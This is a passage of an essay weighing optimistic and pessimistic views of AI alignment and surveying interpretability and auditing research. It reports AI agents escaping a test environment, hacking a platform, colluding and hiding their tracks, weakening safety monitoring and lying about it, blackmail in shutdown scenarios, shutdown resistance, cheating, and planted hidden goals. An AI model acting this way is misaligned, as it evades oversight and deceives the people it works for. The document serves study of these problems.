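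Quintin Pope made a detailed case for this view in 2023, as a PhD student at Oregon State University. That September, according to the university's *The conscience of AI*, he won a $50,000 first prize for an essay arguing against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new areas while the AI diverges from human values. Earlier that year he had responded point by point to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity.

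### Why evolution may be the wrong comparison

In reply to Yudkowsky's argument from evolution and contraception, Pope argued that evolution and AI training act on different things. A person's genome sets up how the brain learns, and the connections between brain cells store what it has learned. In an AI, the training code sets up the learning and the parameters store the result. Evolution could change only the genome, so each generation had to learn its values afresh, whereas AI training changes the parameters directly. Pope compared evolution's task to sending a plane to an airport by choosing the shape of its fuselage at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

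Contraception is a poor example of trained values failing in a new situation. Ancient and modern people have different minds, which learned from different experiences. Ancient people also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have learned to value it. A model trained on human writing, however, has plenty of material to form a concept of human values from.

Yudkowsky's other example is ice cream, which didn't exist when human tastes evolved. Pope argues that people like ice cream because eating it triggers a reward in the brain, and concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He doesn't claim this is easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

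This is a good reply to the argument from evolution, and it removes much of Yudkowsky's support for a very low prior, but it doesn't establish a high one. CoinRun's agent learned the wrong goal even though training adjusted its parameters directly and rewarded only what its designers wanted. A language model could do the same if users always pressed a thumbs-up button when they were happy, because it might come to value either the button or the happiness. Pope could fairly answer that more varied training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun, but someone had to know which two goals the training needed to separate.

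### Why acceptable values might be easy to learn

Pope thinks the minds people can actually build occupy a small region near humanity, whereas Yudkowsky pictures humanity in one tiny corner of a giant sphere of possible minds. The brain and today's models both learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of learning from reward, and the models learn largely from human text. Pope also expects developers to find it easier to instil goals that people often demonstrate. Human writing contains many examples of people acting on ordinary values, but almost none of anyone copying a strawberry cell by cell, which is Yudkowsky's test of whether an AI can safely carry out a narrow task.

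A model could resemble people closely and still be unsafe with great power, as Carlsmith's point about dictators suggests. But if Pope is right about the region, we shouldn't estimate the prior from the claim that most values that fit the training are disastrous, because training won't sample those values evenly.

Alex Turner, who worked with Pope on a theory of how values form, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that common kinds of reinforcement learning needn't produce a reward optimiser. By his definition, an agent rewarded for eating pizza is a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Pope made a similar point about prediction. A language model told that it can influence which texts will go into its future training doesn't just pick the ones that are easiest to predict. Training a model to do something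 well evidently doesn't always make that the model's goal. This removes one candidate for a dangerous goal, but the others have to be considered separately.

Pope also rejected the comparison with computer security, where a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none because attackers adapt to it. He argued that a training method that produced good values 99% of the time would keep doing so, since no intelligent opponent is looking for its flaws. Developers could improve on 99% by training several models and having them check each other. He accepted that if training failed badly enough, the misaligned AI would itself become an opponent.

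Even a 99% chance of good values in each system may not be enough if the world depends on many systems. With 100 independently trained systems, the chance that at least one has bad values is 63%. Pope addressed this concern in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, a debate that Shapira recorded in October 2023 and republished in March 2026. He said that bad values don't give an AI superpowers, and that people with well-behaved AIs and far more computing power would defeat someone who built a bad one. His argument assumes that the well-behaved AIs stay well-behaved when they encounter badly behaved ones.

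### Changing a model without understanding it

In late 2023, Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, published the essay *AI is easy to control*. Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, and says he is much more pessimistic.

Belrose and Pope's argument depends on developers' access to a model's parameters. Developers can use training to measure how each parameter affects the model's performance and adjust them all, which a parent can't do with a child's brain. They call AI a "white box" for this reason, though they don't mean that anyone understands the parameters. In Carlsmith's terms, they claim that developers have enough write access to do without most of the read access. They expect training to remove even a secret plot to kill people, because the parts of the network that maintained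 the plot could instead improve performance on the training task.

How far this works depends on how a bad motive affects the model during training. Training can penalize a plot that takes up a lot of the network or leads to worse answers, but it puts no pressure on a motive that does neither. In Baines and colleagues' dispatcher experiment, for instance, the examples in which both motives led to the same ship put no pressure on either. Developers can change any number in the network, but they still have to notice that something needs changing.

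Matthew Barnett argued, also in 2023, that GPT-4 could already distinguish outcomes people value from outcomes they don't about as well as most people can, and that earlier writers on AI risk had expected this part of the problem to be much harder. For example, people used to worry that an AI asked to get someone out of a burning building might blow the building up, but a language model can easily explain why that would be a terrible result. Developers can question such a model and use its answers without having to find the knowledge inside it.

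This is progress on two of the four questions about a model's values, because it suggests that the model represents human values and that their content is roughly right. It doesn't show whether those values drive the model's choices, or whether anything else does. Barnett's claim was that models know human values, and it is a mistake to read it as a claim that they hold them. A psychopath, for example, may know exactly what other people consider cruel without caring. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* objects to Belrose and Pope on the same grounds, arguing that learning human values doesn't automatically make an AI pursue them.

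Knowledge of values could still raise the prior indirectly. A model that judges outcomes well can help score another model's behaviour, so that training rewards fewer bad actions. This only works if the judge reports its judgement honestly and understands the consequences of the behaviour it scores, which are harder to understand when the other model's plans are more complicated.

### The estimates and what they say about interpretability

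Pope's republished debate with Shapira shows that his 2023 view relied little on interpretability. He said alignment had "been basically solved", in the sense that engineers had solved car suspension by the 1960s. A suspension from that time wouldn't suit a modern racing car, but engineers knew how to keep improving the design. To predict what a model would do, Pope looked at its training data. He reasoned that an AI that writes moving poetry must have learned from examples that somebody or something had marked as moving, and he expected people to be able to understand at least part of that marking.

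Shapira objected that an AI might one day ask people to approve a DNA sequence they couldn't tell was lethal. Pope doubted that an AI could become so capable in an area without data that separated good actions from bad ones there. He added that an overseer needn't be as clever as the system it oversees. In his account of the brain, a fairly simple system rewards a much cleverer learning system, and human values come from this process. Much of the disagreement is again about retries, since Shapira replied that the simple system usually gets another chance to correct the clever one, but might not get one with a superintelligence.

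Turner's estimates have moved more than Pope's. In late 2021 he thought there was an 80–85% chance of doom if people developed AI with general human-level abilities. By the summer of 2026 his estimate was 25%. He told Shapira that summer that meeting Pope in early 2022 had made him rethink how hard alignment was. He thought technical alignment had gone "super awesome", although he wouldn't describe what companies were doing as safe development.

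| Who | When | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | Early 2023 | About 5% | Doom |
| Pope | October 2023 | 4% | Doom |
| Belrose and Pope | Late 2023 | 1% | Human extinction from AI |
| Turner | Late 2021 | 80–85% | Doom, if people develop human-level AI |
| Turner | Summer 2026 | 25% | Doom |
| Turner | October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity within ten years |

The last figure comes from NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, which covers a talk Turner gave after leaving Google DeepMind. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) notes that he had already put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three in a Guardian essay on 14 September, in a passage that gave no time limit. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reports that he described the number as intuitive and that it covered a catastrophic derailment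 of civilisation as well as extinction. The change from 25% may therefore be partly due to a difference in the question.

His reasons have changed more clearly. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner argued that there was no good evidence that future language models would become an existential risk without someone prompting them to pursue a large-scale task. In October 2026 he warned that AI could kill everyone without being instructed to, and that researchers don't know how to reliably embed priorities in it. He still considers trustworthy AI a solvable scientific problem. He wants companies to slow their largest training runs and governments to send in independent auditors. EconoTimes reports that he also called for AI that people can understand and trust, so he no longer seems to think it matters little if people can't check an AI's values.

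How much verification could help depends on the estimated risk. If half of all models with bad values would cause a catastrophe, a total risk of 4% means the chance of bad values is at most 8%, so the prior probability of good values is at least 92%. Perfect verification could then add at most 4 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with up to 33 for someone who puts the risk at one in three.

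### How AI agents have behaved

Fortune counted 19 cases of agents misbehaving that OpenAI had published by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In June, one agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) describes a larger incident in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 that had secretly coordinated, and that many had tried to hide what they had done.

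The nineteen cases count against the idea that models trained on human text will behave acceptably unless a user tries to make them misbehave. In 2023, Pope pointed out that ChatGPT didn't try to break its own rules and that users had to trick it into doing so, but nobody had asked the July agents to attack a real business. The cases don't give a failure rate, because OpenAI's agents carry out a vast number of tasks.

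Inferring the agents' values from these cases is harder. On 20 October OpenAI described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reports that OpenAI thought the cause might be benign, an agent persisting too hard with its task, but had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI could see exactly what the agents had done but couldn't tell why, and interpretability would have to explain that.

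Agents that work together, as those in July did, might also pick up bad behaviour from one another. An agent that rarely cheats alone might start cheating after it sees a teammate get away with it.

People often copy a colleague's shortcuts, so the same failing in AIs could fit Pope's view that models absorb human patterns from their data. It is also very different from wanting to take over. But it would weaken the idea that many good AIs would keep a few bad ones in check, since the good ones might join in. A developer who tested agents one at a time could then badly misjudge how they would behave together. The developer could address this by testing them in groups instead of looking inside them.

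An optimist can reply that people noticed OpenAI's incidents, so developers can train the behaviour away, much as OpenAI made ChatGPT harder to trick by training it against tricks that users had found. This is a reasonable account of how ordinary engineering improves, but it covers only failures that someone notices, and the agents that tried to cover their tracks were trying to avoid detection.

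Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models and 100 of them have bad values. Of those 100, 80 misbehave in tests and 20 don't, perhaps because they recognise a test without saying so. If the developer discards the 80, about 2% of the remaining models have bad values. If it retrains the 80 until they behave, and this fixes half of them while the other half learn to hide the problem, 6% of all the models have bad values. Either result is better than the original 10%, so the optimist's reply has some force. But in both cases none of the models the developer keeps misbehaves in the tests, so it can't tell from the results whether the figure is 2% or 6%.

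### What would create a need for verification

Pope's argument would fail under fairly definite conditions. He trusted training because people can read the data and judge which actions in it are good. That becomes less true when an AI learns from long tasks whose results a computer scores, or when other AIs do the judging. NDTV reports that a researcher at a leading laboratory told Turner that people there had stopped checking AI-generated work themselves and had built another AI to monitor the first. If people no longer judge most of what a model learns from, someone who shares Pope's premises has less reason to expect good values and more reason to want another way to check for them.

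Failures that get worse after correction should also worry an optimist. For example, if developers trained agents not to weaken their monitoring and later found them weakening it more discreetly, the record of successful fixes would no longer be reassuring. A failure that developers can reproduce, explain and fix is reassuring, even if it is embarrassing.

The discovery most damaging to this case would be a model that had passed every behavioural test but had a harmful motive nobody had planted. Suppose someone is 96% confident that training usually works, and thinks this discovery would be 25 times as likely if training often failed. The discovery should cut their confidence to 49%, and they would then need verification nearly as much as many pessimists do. But ordinary testing would not reveal the motive, so unless the model acted on it, somebody would probably have to look inside the model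 to find it.

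## Whether models contain values that can be located

Searching a model for a harmful motive can work only if the motive exists there in a form researchers could find. Amodei's brain scan and Olah's audits depend on this assumption, and Wentworth's plan to find a model's concept of human values and build on it depends on a similar one. A trained network might instead contain thousands of habits that together look like a value from the outside, with no part that corresponds to the value itself.

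Since 2023, researchers have found many patterns inside models that they can edit to change the models' behavior. Whether any of these patterns counts as a value depends on whether it encodes a value that guides the model's choices or only information about that value.

### Known values and held values

A model can represent a value accurately without holding it, much as a historian can understand what a Viking thought honourable without sharing that view. The model holds the value if the representation helps determine what it does. Any model that predicts human writing well has to represent what people care about, so finding such a representation is little evidence that the model is safe. The dispatcher models that quoted the Charter and then chose profit represented its values but did not hold them, at least in those cases.

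To test whether a model acts on a value or only represents it as a topic, a researcher finds a pattern of activation that seems to represent the value, predicts how the model's choices would differ if the pattern were stronger or weaker, and then changes it. If the model represents honesty only as a topic, suppressing the pattern should make the model worse at discussing honesty but no more likely to lie. Strengthening the pattern shows that it can influence a choice, but the researcher has to suppress it to find out whether the choice already depended on it. The researcher then has to repeat the test in situations that weren't used to find the pattern, since a pattern for honesty about medicine could easily be mistaken for one for honesty in general.

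A feature's label is a poor guide to what strengthening the feature will do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was given a scenario about an AI assistant that learns it will soon be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. The researchers found several features that seemed to represent desperation and strengthened each in turn. One made the model resort to blackmail, and the others had no effect. The effective feature fed into later features concerned with acting on desperation, whereas the others fed into features concerned with discussing it.

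The researchers also assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular question when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely suppressing each one was to change the answer, and scored the rankings so that 0 was perfect and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activate each feature most, which are the usual basis for a label. It scored 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it feeds into. Anthropic presents these as informal early results, but they suggest that ordinary labels hardly help identify which of several similar features affects a choice.

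### Goals and plans in small networks

Researchers first located a goal this way in a small network that solved mazes. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese that was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Always predicting that it would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A formula using three distances, such as the straight-line distance between the cheese and the point where the paths divide, was right 82.4% of the time. The network therefore seemed to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influenced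 which one it pursued.

They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of the channels, activations were high wherever the cheese was. When they replaced the activations in those channels with ones recorded in a maze with the cheese in a different place, the network's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. It changed in 11% when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze.

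This answers the first two of the four questions for the goal of reaching the cheese. The network represented that goal, and the representation drove its choices. The answer to the fourth question, whether anything else drove them, is clearly yes. Reaching the corner was a competing goal, and moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese. Subtracting a pattern associated with the cheese made the network much less likely to seek it, but adding the same pattern did nothing. A researcher who had only tried adding the pattern might have concluded that it was unimportant.

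Later work found plans inside a network that nobody had programmed to plan. The network played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't always undo a bad push. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation that influenced the network's actions and predicted them about 50 steps ahead.

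Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Certain channels each represent a direction, and a high activation at a location means the network will push a box in that direction when the box gets there. These activations form paths, which the network extends forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path turns out badly, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path replace it.

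This is good evidence that training can produce the kind of planning that "Just Retarget the Search" relies on. But it answers the first two questions only for plans. The puzzle sets the aim of getting boxes onto targets, and the experiments show how the network pursues that aim. They don't show where the aim is in the network or whether anyone could replace it.

### Preferences in language models

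A language model has no cheese to look for, so researchers first have to work out what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They then looked for scores, or utilities, that would account for the answers. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers, and the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is:

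P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

Here Φ is the function that turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities one point apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the one with the higher average 84% of the time.

No set of utility scores can fit a model's preferences well if those preferences are circular, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular, and the scores fitted better as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations, and in larger models the probes were nearly as accurate as the scores themselves. Some of the rankings were surely unintended. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese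 life, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly.

These results bear mainly on the first question. They are also worrying evidence on the third, whether the content is what developers intended. They are weaker evidence on the second, because a model that only knew how AI assistants tend to answer such questions could produce the same rankings and activations. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities guide other answers, although the museum fire question is also hypothetical.

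Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They had two models choose which task to complete from pairs drawn from a pool of 6,000, and fitted utilities to the choices in the same way. They then used a probe to find a preference vector, a single direction in the activations that tracks how strongly the model favours a task. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions for unseen tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured utilities, which fell only to 0.83 for topics left out of its training.

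To test whether the vector drove choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Moving from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one raised the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. So in Gemma, the vector influences choices and doesn't only encode knowledge. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe's predictions were even better, with a correlation of 0.94, but the same kind of steering had no comparable effect. A researcher could therefore have read Qwen's preferences very accurately without having found anything that could change them. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's different architecture may explain why steering didn't work as well.

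The vector's content is also easy to misunderstand, because it seems to represent whatever the current character favours. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma 500 pairs of responses on matching topics, one harmful and one benign. Under the model's normal character, the harmful responses scored an average of 4.5 points lower on the vector than the benign ones. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, they scored 1.2 points higher. Scores from a similar probe built on a separate network that only encodes text did not reverse, which suggests that the change reflected more than the prompt's wording. A developer might mistake the vector for a preference for helpfulness and strengthen it, but doing so made the evil character more evil.

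### Characters and emotional states

If preferences depend on the character a model is playing, researchers might look for the character instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one method, called persona vectors. A researcher starts with a description of a trait, records the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtracts the average without the trait from the average with it. Steering with the resulting vector strengthens or weakens the trait. Researchers can also monitor activations along the vector, because a shift may indicate that training has changed the model's character.

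OpenAI researchers used a related method to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. After GPT-4o was trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the cause of emergent misalignment with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features. They compared activations on 44 test questions before and after the training that produced the misalignment, kept 1,000 promising features whose activation had risen, and steered with each of them. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, which they labelled "toxic persona", made the original model give malicious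 answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Researchers could sometimes use this feature to detect that a training method would cause misalignment before behavioural tests showed it.

The test in both directions makes this a strong answer to the second question, though the researchers chose the ten features partly because they steered answers to those 44 questions. They also knew which behaviour they were trying to explain, whereas a developer looking for an unknown motive would have no such behaviour to help narrow down 2.1 million features. The bad training apparently weakened the model's ordinary assistant character as well as strengthening the toxic persona, and both changes influenced its behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that a feature for the assistant character had fallen more than any other, and that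 strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1%.

Some influences on a model's choices, such as its internal representations of emotions, don't look like values. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions, and found a pattern of activation for each one. The patterns responded to more than emotional words. For example, as a user reported taking larger and more dangerous doses of a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the one for "calm" weakened. The researchers also gave the model pairs of activities from a set of 64 and had it choose one from each pair. Strengthening patterns for positive emotions while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

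An early version of the model committed blackmail in 22% of runs across scenarios like the one in the desperation experiment. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" raised the rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Moderately strengthening "anger" also raised the rate, but strengthening it a lot led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Strengthening "desperate" during impossible programming tasks made the model cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical.

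*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that these patterns only partly resemble human emotions, because they change the model's output but don't reorganise its attention, motivation and decision speed as emotions do in animals. This is a fair objection to calling them emotions, but a developer worried about blackmail doesn't need to decide whether they are. Finding these patterns settles the first two questions for states such as desperation, but it makes the fourth harder, because a model could have acceptable values and still do something terrible in a state that its developers never examined.

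### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that doesn't require researchers to choose a trait or emotion first. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction in the activations for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Each direction is the one that, on average across 1,000 varied texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. The lens can then list the words a model is closest to using, even if it never writes them. The "workspace" consists of the few such concepts active at a time. The model appears to use them for deliberate reasoning, while more automatic processing happens elsewhere.

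In one experiment, a model represented a preference that usually didn't affect what it wrote. Researchers found out which of two outcomes Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then started its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" immediately became prominent in the workspace, but the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. When the researchers instead started its answer with a factual mistake or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preference, it defended the mistake only 3% of the time.

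Another experiment found that a model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of six blackmail scenarios, and in 71% of runs it stated that it was in a test. When the researchers removed the workspace directions for about 30 words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most of the other runs, it refused on ethical grounds. Ethical concepts therefore probably accounted for much of its restraint, but a developer who watched only the normal runs could not have separated their effect from that of recognising the test.

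The clearest link between an intended value and behaviour came from training in which the researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks with questions such as what the most honest thing to do would be. They trained it to give thoughtful, principled answers, but didn't train its conduct in the tasks themselves. They then tested it, without interruptions, on 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. When asked for a progress report, the original model scored 0.25 for dishonesty on a scale from 0 to 1, and the newly trained model scored 0.07.

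Words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more prominent in the workspace. When the researchers removed 176 directions for concepts like these, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. The removal therefore undid 0.15 of the 0.18 improvement. In a second test, which used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing similar concepts raised it only to 0.23. Much of the remaining improvement probably came from something outside the researchers' list of concepts.

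This experiment comes closest to answering the first three questions together, because the researchers knew which value they wanted to instil, saw it appear, and showed that the better conduct depended on it. On the fourth question, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that watching the workspace isn't enough, because a bad habit practised often enough might become automatic and bypass it. The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. If it listed "deceive", "user" and "avoid", the model might be avoiding deception, or planning to deceive a user and avoid being caught. The method did detect signs of goals planted in two other models, but those signs were single words that happened to be informative.

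### Values that change with the situation

A model may have no settled values for a check to find. The maze network's goal changed with the layout, and what Gemma's preference vector favored changed with the character. According to Anthropic, the emotion patterns are mostly local too, and follow whatever is relevant to the text the model is about to write. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences that stayed the same across all the characters and found no clear sign of one.

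This kind of change need not prevent verification if researchers can learn what it depends on. In the maze, predictions based on the three distances made over a third fewer errors than always guessing the same outcome. Gilg and colleagues also found that different characters share some of the same machinery. The evil character's utilities were slightly negatively correlated with the normal character's (−0.15), yet a probe built on the normal character predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. That is better than the normal character's preferences would suggest, but it explains only about 6% of the variation.

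A character that comes from training may share much less with the normal assistant than a prompted one does. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to behave like a sadist, instead of prompting it to, a probe built on the normal assistant could predict almost nothing about the sadist's preferences, and a probe built on the sadist did no better on the assistant's. This case is more troubling for a developer because the bad values that value learning has to avoid come from training, so a probe that works for every character a user can request might still fail on a character with those values.

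A more hopeful reply is that values too scattered to locate may also be too scattered to cause the worst disasters. A model whose aims changed with every conversation would struggle to carry out a long plan to take power. Mazeika and colleagues' results also suggest that stable preferences become easier to find as models become more capable. But some harmful acts, such as blackmail, don't require a stable aim. A model could also keep a single character throughout a long task, and thousands of copies of it could all respond to the same trigger.

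### Several explanations of the same network

Another doubt concerns the test itself. Suppose a tiny network has to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It might check whether at least one is on and then rule out the case where both are, or it might check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". These procedures differ but give the same output for all four possible inputs.

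Looking inside a network may not show which procedure it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues worked in a setting where they could list and test every candidate explanation, and found that several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations. Several procedures passed a strict causal test, in which researchers swap internal activations between inputs and check that the output changes exactly as the procedure predicts. Even for one procedure, more than one part of the network could play the same role.

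A successful edit doesn't prove that a researcher has found the only correct explanation. Similarly, Gilg and colleagues found several preference vectors, at right angles to each other, that all tracked their models' choices on familiar kinds of task. They claim only that such a vector exists, not that theirs is unique.

This is harmless when the rival explanations predict the same behavior for every possible input, as they do when a network has only four. But nobody can test a language model on every input. One explanation of a dispatcher might be that it obeys the Charter unless the price difference exceeds some limit, and another that it always weighs the Charter against profit. Both could fit every choice and every edit at ordinary prices, yet predict different choices when the price difference is very large.

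A developer can look for experiments that would distinguish between the explanations, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. It would be enough if every explanation that survived the tests predicted the same behaviour in the situations that could lead to a catastrophe. This is easier than finding the one true explanation, but it is still hard because someone has to think of the rival explanations first.

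### Desires that no single part contains

A model may also have a desire that isn't a distinct object in its network. Nanda's team studied a model that interfered with its own shutdown because it treated finishing its maths problems as required. Another model might resist shutdown because of several habits, such as completing tasks, protecting files and keeping programs running. Someone might reasonably say that this model wants to stay on, even though none of the habits is about staying on and no single feature represents the desire.

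The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a form of interpretability suited to this possibility in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It would describe an AI in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting a project to succeed. Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system. The system would take a full description of an AI's computations, and perhaps facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the AI's attitudes.

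In Chalmers's proposal for thought logging, identifying the mechanism behind an attitude is an optional addition, called mechanism logging, for cases where it is possible. The proposal therefore allows for a desire that follows from many facts about a system but isn't located in any of them. The system's surroundings may also matter, because the same computations could amount to different desires in different environments. Chalmers points out that people have nothing like thought logging for each other, only piecemeal methods that rely mostly on behaviour and occasionally on known correlations with brain states.

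Someone using a thought logger would still need rules for inferring desires from computations. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine those rules, and a complete record of the computation may not determine them either. Two careful interpreters might disagree about whether the model in the shutdown example has one desire or several habits.

For verification, their disagreement matters only if it leads to different predictions. If both expect the model to allow a shutdown once its tasks are finished, a developer can act on that without deciding who is right. But the two descriptions usually lead to different predictions in some situation. Only a model with the goal of staying on would be expected to look for new ways to do so when its old habits no longer help. To test for that goal, the developer would have to create that situation or find machinery inside the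 model that could invent new methods of staying on.

### What a check would have to find

A located value doesn't have to be in one place. It could be a pattern spread across many channels, or a set of tendencies together with the conditions that trigger them. It is useful for verification because researchers can use it to predict choices nobody has yet observed, and because editing it changes those choices by about the amount they predicted. The amount matters because a value may give way when upholding it requires a large enough sacrifice, as the Charter did.

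The account would also have to remain accurate when training changes the model's character and when the model stops believing it is being tested. Researchers would need to know how much of the model's behaviour the account leaves unexplained, and whether that part could matter if the model had a real opportunity to take power. None of the experiments so far meets this standard. The study of honesty in Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most encouraging, but its list of concepts left much of the improvement unexplained in one of the two tests.

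The standard is harder to meet if values are spread out. Suppose a model's behavior with real power depended on 20 separate tendencies, and researchers had a 95% chance of understanding each one. If their errors were independent, they would have a 36% chance of understanding all 20. The chance would be higher if the same insight explained many of the tendencies, which is plausible because the characters share machinery.

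Anyone who concludes that values are scattered should therefore be less confident that interpretability will ever show that a model is safe. Their confidence that it will catch a bad model need not fall nearly as much, because finding a single tendency that reliably leads to serious harm is enough to reject a model.

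## How well current tools find hidden goals

Nobody has a collection of AI models that acquired dangerous goals by accident, so researchers can't directly measure how often a check would detect such goals. Instead, they plant a goal in a model and ask investigators who don't know the goal to identify it. The results of these auditing games are the closest researchers have to a measured detection rate.

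### A goal planted on purpose

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an auditing game built around a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its planted motive was to get high scores from its reward model, the network that rates a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the researchers planted this motive. The model first read invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study that found 52 biases in all reward models. Some of these were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but one was against advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

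*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the motive. This is encouraging but not very informative, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four attempts were on the same model.

It is also unclear how much the internal tools contributed. When Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents, it found that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to winning. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success depended heavily on access to the training data. Agents could win with a sparse autoencoder only when it had been trained on data that included the invented Oxford documents, so the autoencoder may have been partly an indirect way of searching for those documents. A developer whose model had picked up a bad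 goal by accident might have no such documents to find.

### Automated investigators

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but AI agents can start over as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the reward-pleasing model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the model's motive in 13% of runs. In the others, it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may overstate its ability.

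AuditBench covers many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

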